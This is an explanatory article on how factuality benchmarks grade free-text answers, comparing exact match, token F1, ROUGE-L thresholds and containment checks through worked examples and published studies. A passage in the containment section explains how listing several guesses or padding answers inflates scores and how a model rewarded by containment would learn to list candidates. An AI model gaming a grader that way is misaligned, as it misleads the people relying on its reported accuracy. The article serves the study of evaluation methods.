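# How factuality benchmarks grade answers: string matching, containment, answer equivalence and model judges

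## What does a factuality benchmark grade, and what counts as a grading error?

A factuality benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers use it to measure how often a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write text, gets facts right. Each question comes with one or more reference answers, which the benchmark stores as correct (many papers call them gold answers). The model's response is its entire free-text reply. A grader decides whether the response is correct. The grader may be a rule that compares strings of characters, a trained model, a second language model with written instructions, or a person. Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly.

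A benchmark publishes the share of responses that its grader accepted. That number equals accuracy only if the grader makes no mistakes or wrongly accepts as many responses as it wrongly rejects. Grading mistakes are easy to make because one fact can be worded in many ways. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Lionel Messi, who may also appear in a response as Messi, Leo Messi or Lionel Andrés Messi. A program that compares characters treats these as four different answers. A person can see that they all refer to the same man, but human grading is slow and expensive, and a single benchmark run can produce thousands of responses.

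### From copied answers to written ones

Three question sets recur in the research on grading. For *Natural Questions* (2019), Redfield, Epstein and colleagues collected real, anonymised Google queries. Annotators read a Wikipedia page for each query and marked a long answer (usually a paragraph) and a short one (one or more names or things), if the page had them. For *TriviaQA* (2017), Joshi, Choi and colleagues gathered about 95,000 questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, then collected documents that contained the answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions, each intended to have a single, indisputable answer.

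The two older sets date from a period when systems mostly looked answers up. Joshi and colleagues framed their task as reading comprehension, where the system receives a question and some documents, and the correct answer is a string that appears in them. An "extractive" system of that period copied text from a document, typically a name or a date. Its output therefore took the same form as the reference answer, and comparing the two strings was a reasonable way to grade it.

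A large language model can answer from what it learned in training, without a document to copy from, and it words the answer itself. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, attribute much of the difficulty of grading to this shift from extractive to generative systems, because the newer answers are longer and less likely to match any listed reference answer. Even with narrower questions, models still often write more than the question requires, as Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) observe in *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned and reduced version of SimpleQA. One of their questions asks who governed the Indian state of Assam for a few months in 1949. The reference answer is just the name Sri Prakasa, but the response they print is three sentences long and includes the dates of his term and a remark on how the question's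 dates fall within it.

Both SimpleQA papers describe Natural Questions and TriviaQA as saturated, meaning that recent models score too high on them for the scores to distinguish between models. The old sets are still useful for studying graders because researchers have collected human verdicts on thousands of responses to them.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A grader can make two kinds of error. In a false acceptance it grades a wrong response as correct, and in a false rejection it grades a correct response as wrong. Some papers call these lenient and strict errors, so let l be the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts, and s the share of correct responses that it rejects. These rates have different denominators, and neither measures how many responses were wrong or correct to begin with.

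The effect on the published score follows by counting. Suppose a model answers N questions and its true accuracy is a. It has then given aN correct responses, and the grader accepts a share 1 − s of them. It has also given (1 − a)N wrong responses, and the grader accepts a share l of those. Adding the accepted responses and dividing by N gives the measured score m:

m = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)l

An abstention, a response that declines to answer, counts as not correct here. Statisticians have long used the same relation for imperfect medical tests. Two recent papers on language models as graders start from it: *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), by Lee, Zeng and colleagues. Both use the medical terms, sensitivity for 1 − s and specificity for 1 − l.

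If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a grader with s = 0.10 and l = 0.15 rejects 6 of the 60 correct responses and accepts 6 of the 40 wrong ones. It reports 54 + 6 = 60 correct, which is the right score, even though it misgraded 12 responses. An accurate total therefore doesn't show that the individual grades are accurate. The 12 errors still affect any work that uses the grades individually, such as testing whether a method can detect a model's false answers.

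Whether the errors cancel also depends on the model's true accuracy. Subtracting a from both sides of the formula gives m − a = (1 − a)l − as, which is zero only when a = l/(l + s). For the grader above, that point is 0.60. A weaker model with a true accuracy of 20% would score 30% with the same grader, because it gives many wrong responses that the grader could mistakenly accept. A stronger model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 82.5%. Lee and colleagues give the example of a grader with 30% false acceptance and 10% false rejection, for which the errors cancel at a true accuracy of 75%. The measured score is too high for models below that accuracy and too low for models above it.

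If l and s are the same for every model, the measured gap between any two models is the true gap multiplied by 1 − s − l, here 0.75, and their order stays the same as long as l + s is below 1. Anyone who knows both rates can also solve the formula for a, the true accuracy. In practice, the rates depend on the kind of text a model writes. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the grader on Natural Questions, it rejected about 6% of the correct responses from an older retrieval system with terse answers, and about 35% of the correct responses from Bing Chat, which wrote at length. Differences that large can lead a grader to rank a better model below a worse one.

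### Agreement with the reference and truth in the world

Calculating either rate requires knowing which responses are actually correct. Researchers normally leave this to human annotators, who may judge either whether a response agrees with the reference answer or whether it is true.

Wang and colleagues had annotators judge responses against the reference answers, even false ones, for EVOUNA, their collection of human verdicts on five systems' responses to Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They dropped questions whose answers change over time, along with reference answers that were malformed or clearly did not address the question, but deliberately kept references that were false. For example, one question asks whether *Star Wars* was first a book or a film, and annotators had to judge responses against the stored answer, "film", which Wang and colleagues list as a factual error. Kamalloo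 and colleagues instead had annotators judge each answer without knowing whether it came from a model or from the reference list. The annotators could use a search engine to look for evidence.

The two standards give different results when the reference list is incomplete or out of date. Natural Questions has a question on the former name of Beijing, for which the stored answer is Peking, but Kamalloo and colleagues point out that Jicheng, an older name, is also right. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found a question on the largest city in Ohio with Cleveland as its reference, although Columbus has since overtaken it. Under the first standard, a model that answers "Columbus" is wrong, and one that gives the outdated answer, "Cleveland", is right.

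Feng and colleagues also measured how far the standards diverge. They drew 998 responses from EVOUNA, half marked correct and half incorrect, and had two annotators look up the facts for 400. By their weighted estimate, about 30% of the responses that EVOUNA marks incorrect are factually correct, while only about 4% of those it marks correct are factually wrong. These are shares of the responses EVOUNA rejects and accepts, whereas s and l are shares of the true and false responses. Recalculated on that basis from the same counts, EVOUNA's labels reject roughly 22% of the true responses in the sample and accept about 6% of the false ones. The 22% is probably too high for EVOUNA as a whole, because most of its responses are correct and the sample overrepresents rejected ones. Still, a response that agrees with the reference is nearly always true, and one that disagrees may well be true too.

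Careful question-writing reduces benchmark errors. SimpleQA's annotators had to ask "which city" rather than "where", and to avoid questions whose answers could change. A second annotator answered each question independently, and the question was kept only if the two answers matched. Wei and colleagues then gave 1,000 of the finished questions to a third annotator and found real faults in 28, such as two right answers to the same question or reputable sources that contradicted each other. They estimated the benchmark's error rate at around 3%.

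Haas and colleagues later removed 145 of 1,218 SimpleQA questions, about 12%, for ambiguity or conflicting sources. The two figures are closer than they look because, in earlier rounds of selection, they had favoured questions that three leading models all answered incorrectly. A faulty reference answer is one reason three good models might all appear to fail. As models improve, questions with faulty reference answers should make up a growing share of the remaining failures on any benchmark.

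Human labels also vary between annotators. Cohen's kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance. If they agree on a share p of the items, and would agree on a share c by chance given how often each uses each label, kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two annotators who agree on 86% of items, where chance alone would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.72.

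Annotators agree more when they judge answers against a reference than when they judge whether answers are true. Wang and colleagues report kappas of 0.86 to 0.92 for responses to Natural Questions and 0.97 to 1 for TriviaQA, while Feng and colleagues report 0.74 for judgments of truth. Part of that difference is because Feng and colleagues deliberately included many responses on which automatic graders disagreed; on the randomly drawn part of their sample, kappa was 0.85. In Kamalloo and colleagues' study, the two annotators disagreed on 202 of 1,490 answers, mostly where the question was ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date.

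The right standard depends on the purpose. Agreement with the reference is easier to label and reproduce, and it suits a narrow test of whether a grader can recognise an answer that matches a given reference. It cannot show how much error a bad reference introduces, because the labels contain the same fault. A claim about how often a model's answers are true needs labels based on the truth. A grader's reported error rate means little unless the reader knows which standard the annotators were asked to apply.

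### Five responses to one question

The comparison of graders from here on uses one SimpleQA question: which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup? The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. "Open-play" excludes the penalty shoot-out, which Argentina won. The five responses in the table are illustrative, although the first and third closely follow sample replies from Wei and colleagues for the same question.

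| No. | Response | Would a careful person accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Wout Weghorst" | Yes |
| 2 | "Weghorst" | Yes, the surname is enough to identify him |
| 3 | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst both scored" | No, van Dijk did not score |
| 4 | "It was not Wout Weghorst but Virgil van Dijk" | No, it denies the correct answer |
| 5 | "Wout Weghorst scored, and the Netherlands won the match" | It depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure |

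Four of the five responses contain the reference string "Wout Weghorst", but two of those four are plainly wrong. The fifth response is correct without containing the string. Any grader that relies on the string alone will therefore have difficulty grading these responses correctly, whether its rule is strict or lenient.

The response "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst both scored" is wrong because only Weghorst scored. Someone who trusted it would come away with a false belief about who scored, which is what the question asks. Wei and colleagues likewise class a reply that names both players as incorrect, though a lenient reader might want to give it half a mark for including the right name.

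The false statement in response 5, that the Netherlands won, is a side claim, a statement that goes beyond what the question asked, so the reference answer doesn't cover it. Wang and colleagues instruct annotators to judge the direct answer and disregard any explanation after it, so under their guidelines the response is correct. This is sensible if the benchmark is meant to measure whether the model can name who scored. If it is meant to measure how far readers can rely on what the model writes, marking the response correct hides an error that they might believe. Feng and colleagues define a correct answer as one that answers the question "without a material factual error", so annotators must decide whether the result of the match is material.

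Accepting response 5 is therefore a false acceptance on one benchmark and correct grading on another. A benchmark's makers have to decide whether accepting it is an error before they can measure l.

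## Which answers do exact match and word overlap get wrong?

Exact match is the strictest rule in common use and the simplest to program. It has two steps:

1. The program normalises the response and every reference answer: it changes capitals to lower case, deletes punctuation and deletes the articles "a", "an" and "the".
2. It compares the normalised response with each normalised reference answer. If the response is identical to any of them, it counts as correct. Otherwise it counts as wrong.

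The benchmark's score is the percentage of responses that pass. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset with questions people wrote based on Wikipedia paragraphs, defined the metric this way, and research on question answering without a given passage later adopted it.

Of the five responses about the World Cup goal, exact match accepts only "Wout Weghorst". It correctly rejects the response that names two scorers and the one that denies the right answer, but it also rejects the surname alone. It rejects the response that adds a false result for the game because any extra word causes a rejection, so it would also reject the correct response "Wout Weghorst scored, and the Netherlands lost the match".

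Exact match marks some human answers wrong too. *SQuAD* collected at least three human answers to each question in its development and test sets, then graded one person's answer against the others. People scored 77.0%. On *FQuAD* (2020), a French counterpart, they scored 78.4%. The mismatches in *SQuAD* came mostly from optional words, as when one person wrote "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough".

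### Partial credit for shared words

Token F1 softens the rule by counting the words that the response and the reference share. Suppose the response has n words after normalisation, the reference has r, and they have k in common. Precision is k/n, the share of the response's words that are in the reference. Recall is k/r, the share of the reference's words that are in the response. Their harmonic mean simplifies to

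F1 = 2k / (n + r)

When a question has several reference answers, the program keeps the highest score, and the benchmark averages these scores over all questions. The two monsoon answers have two and four words and share two, so the score is (2 × 2) / (2 + 4), or 0.67. Human answers score 86.8% on *SQuAD* by this measure and 92.1% on *FQuAD*.

The table gives the result for each of the five responses, with "Wout Weghorst" as the only reference. The last column gives ROUGE-L, a related score explained below.

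| No. | Response | Exact match | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Wout Weghorst" | Correct | 4/4 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | "Weghorst" | Wrong | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst both scored" | Wrong | 4/10 = 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | "It was not Wout Weghorst but Virgil van Dijk" | Wrong | 4/11 = 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 5 | "Wout Weghorst scored, and the Netherlands won the match" | Wrong | 4/9 = 0.44 | 0.36 |

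Responses 3, 4 and 5 all contain both words of the reference, so their scores differ only because their lengths differ. The word "not" reverses the meaning of response 4 but lowers its score no more than any other extra word would. Response 4 therefore scores 0.36, close to the 0.44 of a response that many benchmarks would accept.

A pass mark between 0.40 and 0.44 would happen to separate these two, but it would fail on other answers. The denial "Not Wout Weghorst" scores 0.80, which is higher than the correct answer "Weghorst", so no pass mark can accept the surname and reject the denial.

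The same problem occurs in real data. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, collected human judgments on answers to *SQuAD* questions and listed cases where token F1 misleads. One question asks what is typical of the weather in Southern California, other than many sunny days. The reference is "infrequent rain". A system that answered "rain" scored 0.67, the same as "Weghorst" above, although its answer means the opposite. Another system scored 0.84 for "P is not equal to NP" where the reference was "NP is not equal to co-NP", although these are different claims in the theory of computation. Correct answers can score zero when they share no words with the reference, as with "Napoleon" and "Napoleon's", or "0.5–1.4 m" and "50–140 cm".

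The formula is also symmetric, so swapping the response and the reference doesn't change the score. A response that omits an essential word can lose as much as one that adds a useful word, though only the omission is an error. Bulian and colleagues argue that a grader should treat the two cases differently and needs access to the question. If the question asks which teachers are retiring, "secondary school" is as good an answer as "secondary school teachers", but a count of shared words ignores the question.

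Bulian and colleagues found that raters judged 55% of the answer pairs that were not exact matches to be equivalent. The ratio of equivalent to non-equivalent answers was similar across token F1 scores above zero, so an answer scoring 0.6 was about as likely to be equivalent as one scoring 0.3. Bulian and colleagues also found that token F1 matches human judgment more closely when a question has more reference answers, so the same response can score differently on two benchmarks only because one lists more reference answers.

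### How a ROUGE-L pass mark limits length

ROUGE-L replaces the count of shared words with L, the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. The score is usually 2L / (n + r). "Weghorst, Wout" has a token F1 of 1.00 but a ROUGE-L of 0.50, because the names are reversed and the longest shared sequence is one word. Programs that compute ROUGE-L normally keep the articles, so response 5 has nine words instead of seven and scores 0.36, the same as the denial in response 4.

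Some researchers set a pass mark for this score and count answers above it as correct. *HIDE and Seek* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations, uses ROUGE-L as one measure of whether a model's output is correct, alongside exact match, which it treats as stricter. With an illustrative pass mark of 0.3, all five responses pass, including the denial and the one that names two scorers.

The response "It was Wout Weghorst who scored from open play for the Netherlands" is complete and entirely correct, but it has twelve words, so it scores 4/14, or 0.29, and fails.

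That result follows from the formula. A response that contains the whole reference in order has L = r, so its score is 2r / (n + r). For a pass mark t, the response passes only if

n ≤ r(2 − t)/t

With a pass mark of t = 0.3, a response that contains the reference can be at most about 5.7 times as long as the reference. A two-word reference allows a response of up to 11 words, and a one-word reference allows up to 5. "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" has eight words, so it fails against the reference "1995" with a score of 0.22. If the pass mark is 0.5, a two-word reference allows only six words. Whether a response containing the reference passes therefore depends only on its length relative to the reference, not on whether the rest of the response is true.

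The same arithmetic raises the scores of short wrong answers. "Wout Faes", a Belgian defender, shares a first name with the reference and scores 0.50. A date with the right day and month but the wrong year scores 0.67. Some programs report only ROUGE-L's recall, L/r. This removes the length limit but gives full marks to every response that contains the reference, including the denial.

ROUGE with a threshold also agreed with human labels less often than a model judge did on *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark whose answers are lists. People labelled 3,313 list items from three recent models as correct or incorrect, and the model judge agreed with them on 92.8% of the items.

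### The correct answers that exact match rejects

Kamalloo and colleagues had annotators judge the answers of 12 systems to 301 questions from Natural Questions. Exact match rejected 493 of the answers that the annotators accepted, because they matched no reference answer. The researchers examined these 493 answers by hand, and the table groups them by the reason for the mismatch.

| Reason for the mismatch | Share of the 493 | Example |
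|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in different words | 50.3% | "citizens" and "ordinary citizens" |
| The question has a list of possible answers, and the references don't cover them fully | 20.6% | "the United States Postal Service" as an example of a US government monopoly |
| Different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for when the US flag gained its 50th star |
| Ambiguous question or false reference | 14% | "Mestizos" as Mexico's largest ethnic group, where the reference is "K'iche" |

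They also have a category for numbers that agree exactly or approximately, such as "about 3.99 degrees" and "3.97 degrees".

Answers with the same meaning as the reference form the largest group. Within it, added or dropped words, as in the "citizens" example, account for 11.4% of all 493 answers. In another 10.1%, the reference appears word for word inside an explanatory sentence, like the one about Michael Jordan above. Variant names, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar", make up 9.3%. The rest of this group are synonyms, more elaborate answers and differences in how the program splits words. Normalisation causes some of the splitting errors. For example, deleting the hyphen in "s-block" gives "sblock", which doesn't match "s block".

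Word overlap would give partial credit to "Ordinary citizens" (0.67) and "July 4, 1960" (0.50), but none to the Postal Service or "Mestizos", which share no words with the references. The list questions and the ambiguous or faulty items together make up about a third of the rejections. In most of them, the main problem is an incomplete or wrong reference list, or a question with more than one reading, rather than the answer's wording. For example, the answer to "when does the next episode of iZombie air?" depends on the day someone asks.

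Ten of the twelve systems behind these shares were retrieval systems that mostly gave short answers, and the other two were versions of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. For current chat models, the share of references inside longer sentences would probably be well above 10.1%. Kamalloo and colleagues judged long answers only by the part that contained the answer, so some of the 493 may also include false claims alongside the correct answer.

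### Longer lists, patterns and shorter answers

The obvious way to handle variant names is to add more reference answers. Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, looked up each reference answer in Freebase, a large database of people, places and things, and added every alias it listed. "Sun Life Stadium" gained five more names, including "Joe Robbie Stadium" and "Dolphins Stadium". For TriviaQA, they used aliases that the dataset's creators had already collected from Wikipedia.

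| Question set | References per question, before and after | References with aliases in the database | Exact match, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1.00 → 14.03 | 88% | 49.9% → 54.7% |
| Natural Questions | 1.74 → 13.04 | 72% | 34.9% → 36.4% |
| *SQuAD* | 1.00 → 5.60 | 32% | 18.9% → 19.6% |

A longer list is bound to raise the score, and Si and colleagues point out that a list of every possible string would give every system a perfect score. They therefore checked 50 newly accepted answers from each set by hand. Of the 150, 145 were correct, so the extra aliases had led to few wrong answers being accepted.

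The gains are still small. On Natural Questions, making the answer list more than seven times as long added 1.5 points, whereas grading by Kamalloo and colleagues' annotators added 12.9 points to the score of a retrieval system of the same general design. Variant names made up only 9.3% of the false rejections they found, which helps explain the gap. A database of named things seldom has entries for numbers or ordinary phrases, and its spelling of a name may differ from the benchmark's. The gain from longer lists was largest on TriviaQA, where 93% of the answers are named entities.

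Aliases can also be wrong for a particular question. When Si and colleagues used the longer lists to find extra training passages for *SQuAD*, 16 of the 50 examples they checked were wrong. One question asked which city in France a torch relay started from, and the database listed "France" as an alias of the answer, "Paris". Another asked for the semi-official nickname of Everton football club, and the database listed "Everton F. C.", the name already in the question, as an alias of "the people's club".

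A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings, so it can cover variants that nobody has listed. The pattern `(wout )?weghorst` makes the first name optional. If it must match the entire response, it accepts "Wout Weghorst" and "Weghorst" and rejects the other three. If it can match anywhere in the response, it accepts all five, including the denial.

Kamalloo and colleagues tested regular expressions as reference answers on CuratedTREC 2002, a set of 444 questions about news articles from the late 1990s. They ran seven systems and had people judge the 1,872 distinct answers. The systems scored on average 9.9 points higher under human judgment than under pattern matching. In their Natural Questions sample, the gap between human judgment and exact match was about 24 points. Patterns probably explain only part of this difference, because the curators of CuratedTREC had already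 removed ambiguous and outdated questions, and the two tests used different sets of systems.

A person has to write a string pattern for each question and foresee how models will phrase the answer. Bulian and colleagues note that the organisers of early question-answering evaluations had proposed such patterns by 2000 and already recognised that they were only approximate.

Researchers can ask the model for shorter answers instead of changing the references. This can raise the exact-match score a lot without much change in how many questions the model gets right. When Kamalloo and colleagues showed InstructGPT 64 sample questions with answers, its exact-match score rose from 12.6% to 33.9%, while its accuracy according to human judges rose only from 71.4% to 75.8%.

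Telling models to be brief doesn't close the gap between exact match and human grading. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues gave nine models 400 TriviaQA questions. Every prompt included five sample questions with short answers, and the chat models were also told to answer in a few words. GPT-4 Turbo still scored 58.25% by exact match and 91.5% when people graded its answers. The chat version of Meta's Llama-2 13B scored 0.25% by exact match and 56.5% with human grading.

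A score of 0.25% means that exact match accepted one answer in 400. People accepted more than half of the answers, so lack of knowledge can't explain the score. The most likely cause is a formatting habit that recurs in nearly every response, such as an opening phrase or a final full stop. Thakur and colleagues' version of exact match ignored capitals, but they don't mention removing punctuation or articles, so fuller normalisation might have recovered some of the correct answers it rejected.

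In their results, the loss also differs between kinds of model. Exact match was 16 to 20 points below the human score for the three base versions of Llama-2, which continue a text in the style of the examples, and 32 to 56 points below it for the three chat versions. Comparing base and chat models by exact match would therefore exaggerate the difference between them.

### Where exact match is still defensible

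Exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer, because the answer would have to be identical to one the benchmark stores as correct. That can happen if the reference is false, as with "K'iche", or if the list includes a bad alias. Normalisation can occasionally erase a difference that matters, as when deleting every full stop turns "3.5" into "35". Such cases are uncommon in lists of names and dates.

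*Inside-Out* (2025), a study of hidden factual knowledge in language models, puts the precision of exact match at 100% by definition. That holds if "correct" means "agrees with the reference", but precision does not measure how many correct answers the rule misses. In the study's data, 669 answers were exact matches. A model judge accepted another 2,887, and of the 135 of these checked by hand, 129 were correct. That rate suggests there were at least 3,400 correct answers in total, of which exact match recognised about a fifth.

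Papers sometimes use the name "exact match" for a looser rule. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) reports "exact match" results under a modified rule that accepts any response containing a reference answer. The denial of Weghorst passes under that rule, so error rates for "exact match" in such papers do not apply to the strict rule.

When false acceptance is close to zero, the formula for the measured score reduces to m = a(1 − s), so the exact-match score is a lower limit on accuracy as judged against the references. Exact match also takes little compute and always gives the same response the same grade. It is therefore reasonable where the form of the answer is fixed, as with extractive systems or tasks that require a bare number or code. Comparing two models by this score requires their false rejection rates, s, to be similar, and the rates for Thakur and colleagues' base and chat models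 were very different.

For free-text responses, exact match still works well as a first pass. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) accepts every exact match automatically and sends only the remaining responses to a model judge. The results were similar to those from judging every response, with fewer calls to the judge. The first pass also prevents model judges from rejecting answers that are identical to a reference. When Thakur and colleagues gave model judges reference answers copied word for word, many of the judges marked some of them wrong. In Kamalloo and colleagues' test, GPT-4 likewise rejected "Jermaine Jackson" as the singer of a song with Michael Jackson, although that name was on the reference list.

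## Why does a long answer pass when it merely contains the right string?

Containment counts a response as correct if a reference answer appears anywhere inside it. Researchers use it where exact match is too strict to be informative. Wang and colleagues graded an older retrieval system by exact match, because its answers averaged about 5 tokens (words or parts of words). They used containment for GPT-3.5, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Bing Chat, whose replies averaged 31 to 50 tokens. One of their questions was where the greasers, a teenage gang, live in the novel *The Outsiders*. The reference answer is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". Bing Chat replied in two sentences that the story is set in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and that the gang lives on the poorer East Side of town. Exact match would reject this reply, but containment accepts it, as did the human annotator.

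### Variants of the rule

Several different programs are called containment. The simplest checks whether the reference appears in the response as an unbroken run of characters, ignoring where words begin and end. The reference "6" therefore matches the response "1966", and once both texts are lowercased, "Iran" matches "Tirana".

Whole-word matching prevents this by requiring the reference's words to appear complete, next to each other and in the same order. "Iran" no longer matches "Tirana", although "6" still matches "6 March". The method depends on clear gaps between words. Tran (2026) used it in *Not One Belief* to study how chat models change their answers when a user disputes them. One model, Meta's Llama-3 8B, kept writing after its answer and added the label of the next turn to its last word without a space, so the program missed correct answers. Cutting the text off before the label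 changed 9% to 19% of the grades for that model's second answers.

Tran's program also accepts a response whether it contains the reference or is contained in it. This correctly accepts "Weghorst" when the reference is "Wout Weghorst". But it also accepts answers that are too vague, such as "Wout", which fits the Belgian defender Wout Faes equally well, or "Oklahoma" when the reference is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". In most programming languages, every string contains the empty string, so a program like this needs a separate check for blank responses.

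Word recall, the last variant, is the recall component of token F1, used alone, so word order doesn't matter. A benchmark can average it over all questions or require 100%. If the reference is "8 September 2010", the answer "September 8, 2010" has a recall of 100%, but the stricter variants reject it.

The table applies the variants to the five responses about the World Cup goal. Plain containment covers both character matching and whole-word matching, because they give the same result on all five.

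| No. | Response | Plain containment | Either direction | Word recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Wout Weghorst" | Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| 2 | "Weghorst" | Wrong | Correct | 0.50 |
| 3 | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst both scored" | Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| 4 | "It was not Wout Weghorst but Virgil van Dijk" | Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| 5 | "Wout Weghorst scored, and the Netherlands won the match" | Correct | Correct | 1.00 |

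Plain containment accepts the denial and rejects the surname, which a careful person would accept. Matching in either direction accepts all five responses, so it doesn't distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones.

### Why added text cannot cause a failure

Plain containment passes any response that includes the reference string, regardless of what else the response says. Text added before or after a passing response therefore can't make it fail, even if that text is false or contradicts the answer. But added text can make a failing response pass by supplying the missing string.

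Exact match and token F1 penalise extra words. Word recall shares plain containment's fault of not penalising them, because its formula divides by the length of the reference and ignores the length of the response. Matching in either direction has the same fault once the response contains the whole reference. When the response lacks the full reference, this method can be oddly strict. "Weghorst" passes because the reference contains it, but "Weghorst scored" fails because neither that phrase nor the reference contains the other.

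Containment grading rewards listing several guesses. Suppose a model's best candidates for a question have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 of being right, and only one can be right. On average, a response that names only the first passes 40% of the time, one that names the first two passes 60%, and one that names all three passes 70%. Adding a fourth candidate would raise the pass rate by that candidate's probability of being right, with no penalty for the wrong answers.

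Listing three names instead of one doesn't add to the model's knowledge of the questions, and the reader has to find out which name is right. By the standard that makes response 3 wrong, none of these lists is a correct answer, so the model's true accuracy is 0%, while its containment score is 70%. In the earlier formula, a is 0 and l is 0.70. A better model that gives one name and is right 60% of the time would rank below it under containment.

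Benchmark scores affect models indirectly, through developers who may choose prompts and training methods by the scores they produce. If a developer used containment as the reward during training, the model would be rewarded directly for listing candidate answers.

### How often models list or pad

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, measured how often models told to be brief give responses that could be shorter without losing information, which they call verbosity compensation. They gave 14 models between 410 and 500 questions from each of five sets. In four sets, the model had to find the answer in a long text, such as a research paper or a book, and the fifth consisted of adapted exam questions. Every reference answer had at most three words. The prompt asked for a single phrase of three words, and any response of more than three tokens counted as verbose.

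About a third of the responses were verbose. Meta's Llama-3 70B had the lowest average rate, 13.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 29.4% over the five sets and reached 50.4% on NarrativeQA, whose questions are about books and film scripts. The excess was usually small. GPT-4o's 252 or so verbose responses on NarrativeQA had 327 surplus tokens in total, about 1.3 each, so much of the 50.4% comes from responses that went slightly over a very tight limit.

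Zhang and colleagues read verbose responses from six combinations of model and question set and sorted them into five types: several answers in a row, repetition of the question, vagueness, extra detail and extra formatting. The mix varied widely. For Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, lists of answers made up 47.6% of the sorted responses to questions about research papers, while repetition of the question made up 67.9% on the exam questions. In one example of a list, the question asked which costumes some teenagers have to wear, and the model answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit". The reference answer is "bunny costumes".

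Containment rejects that list because "rabbit" is a different word from "bunny". The sorting covered only verbose responses that lacked at least part of the reference, so it excluded every list that contained the full answer. The 47.6% therefore shows that listing was common among one model's failures on one set, but not how often a list would have passed.

Verbose responses also scored an average of 12 points lower than concise ones, and they scored lower in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and question set. Their length can't explain the deficit, because Zhang and colleagues chose to score by word recall, which favours longer responses. The models' internal probabilities and the variation between repeated answers also suggested that models were less certain when their responses were verbose. Models seem to pad most on the questions they are least sure of, where an extra guess helps more.

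In this experiment, however, the extra words seldom supplied the answer. When the researchers cut Llama-3 8B's verbose responses to their first four tokens, recall on questions about research papers fell only from 44.9% to 43.1%. The later words had added less than two points, though the prompt's strict length limit left little room for a larger gain. A benchmark that lets models write whole paragraphs gives them more chances to mention the reference answer. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may pad their answers more or less often.

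### How wrong responses come to contain the reference

A wrong response passes only if it mentions the right answer for some other reason, and that reason determines how common false acceptances are on a given benchmark.

Sometimes a response mentions the reference answer only to reject it. Tran gives the example "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", where the reference answer is Edward Hopper. The response passes a containment check because it includes the string "Edward Hopper".

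Tran's experiments produced many rejections of this kind. In one experiment, a model answered 200 TriviaQA questions. Tran then sent a follow-up message that said the model was wrong and gave the correct answer, and counted how many wrong answers became right. Mistral-7B, a small open model, tends to restate the user's suggestion inside a longer sentence. Its count under containment was 49. A language model read Mistral's answers in full and found that some mentioned the correct answer without endorsing it. Excluding those reduced the count to 39, so about a fifth of the apparent corrections were false acceptances.

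The gap was much larger in a later test on 139 questions where Mistral had kept a wrong answer after the user asked again. When the next message stated the correct answer, containment counted 72% of the errors as repaired, and the full reading counted 55%. When the message presented the correct answer as a note from a search, the figures were 71% and 25%, so most of the repairs counted by containment failed the full reading.

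These rates are probably far above those of an ordinary benchmark. The follow-up message contained the reference, so the model only had to quote it to disagree. A model that answers a plain quiz question wrongly has less reason to mention the right answer. However, a wrong answer can also contain the reference when the question names the candidates. One question used by Zhang and colleagues asks whether the genus *Dracula* or *Pistacia* has more species. The reference is "Dracula", and a model replied "Pistacia has more species", which containment rejects. If the model had repeated the question first, as in "Of Dracula and Pistacia, Pistacia has more species", the same wrong answer would have passed.

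Other wrong responses include the reference answer among several candidates, like the response that credits both van Dijk and Weghorst. When a question asks for a list, a response can also be wrong because it gives too few answers. Wang and colleagues told annotators to reject a response that gives one name when the question asks for four. If the benchmark stores the four names as separate reference answers, containment accepts a response that includes only one of them.

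A response can also contain the reference answer without giving it in reply to the question. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the question is who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. The response says that Ernest Hemingway and F. Scott Fitzgerald were close friends and that Hemingway wrote *The Old Man and the Sea*, but it never says who wrote *The Great Gatsby*.

A short reference answer may match by accident. If the reference answer to "How many goals did she score?" is "3", the response "She scored 5 goals in 3 matches" passes even under whole-word matching. Accidental matches are more likely when the response is longer or the reference is shorter, so single digits and common words are the riskiest references and full names are among the safest.

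Finally, a response can give the correct answer and add a false side claim, such as that the Netherlands won the match. Whether a grader is wrong to accept this response depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure.

### What the errors look like in practice

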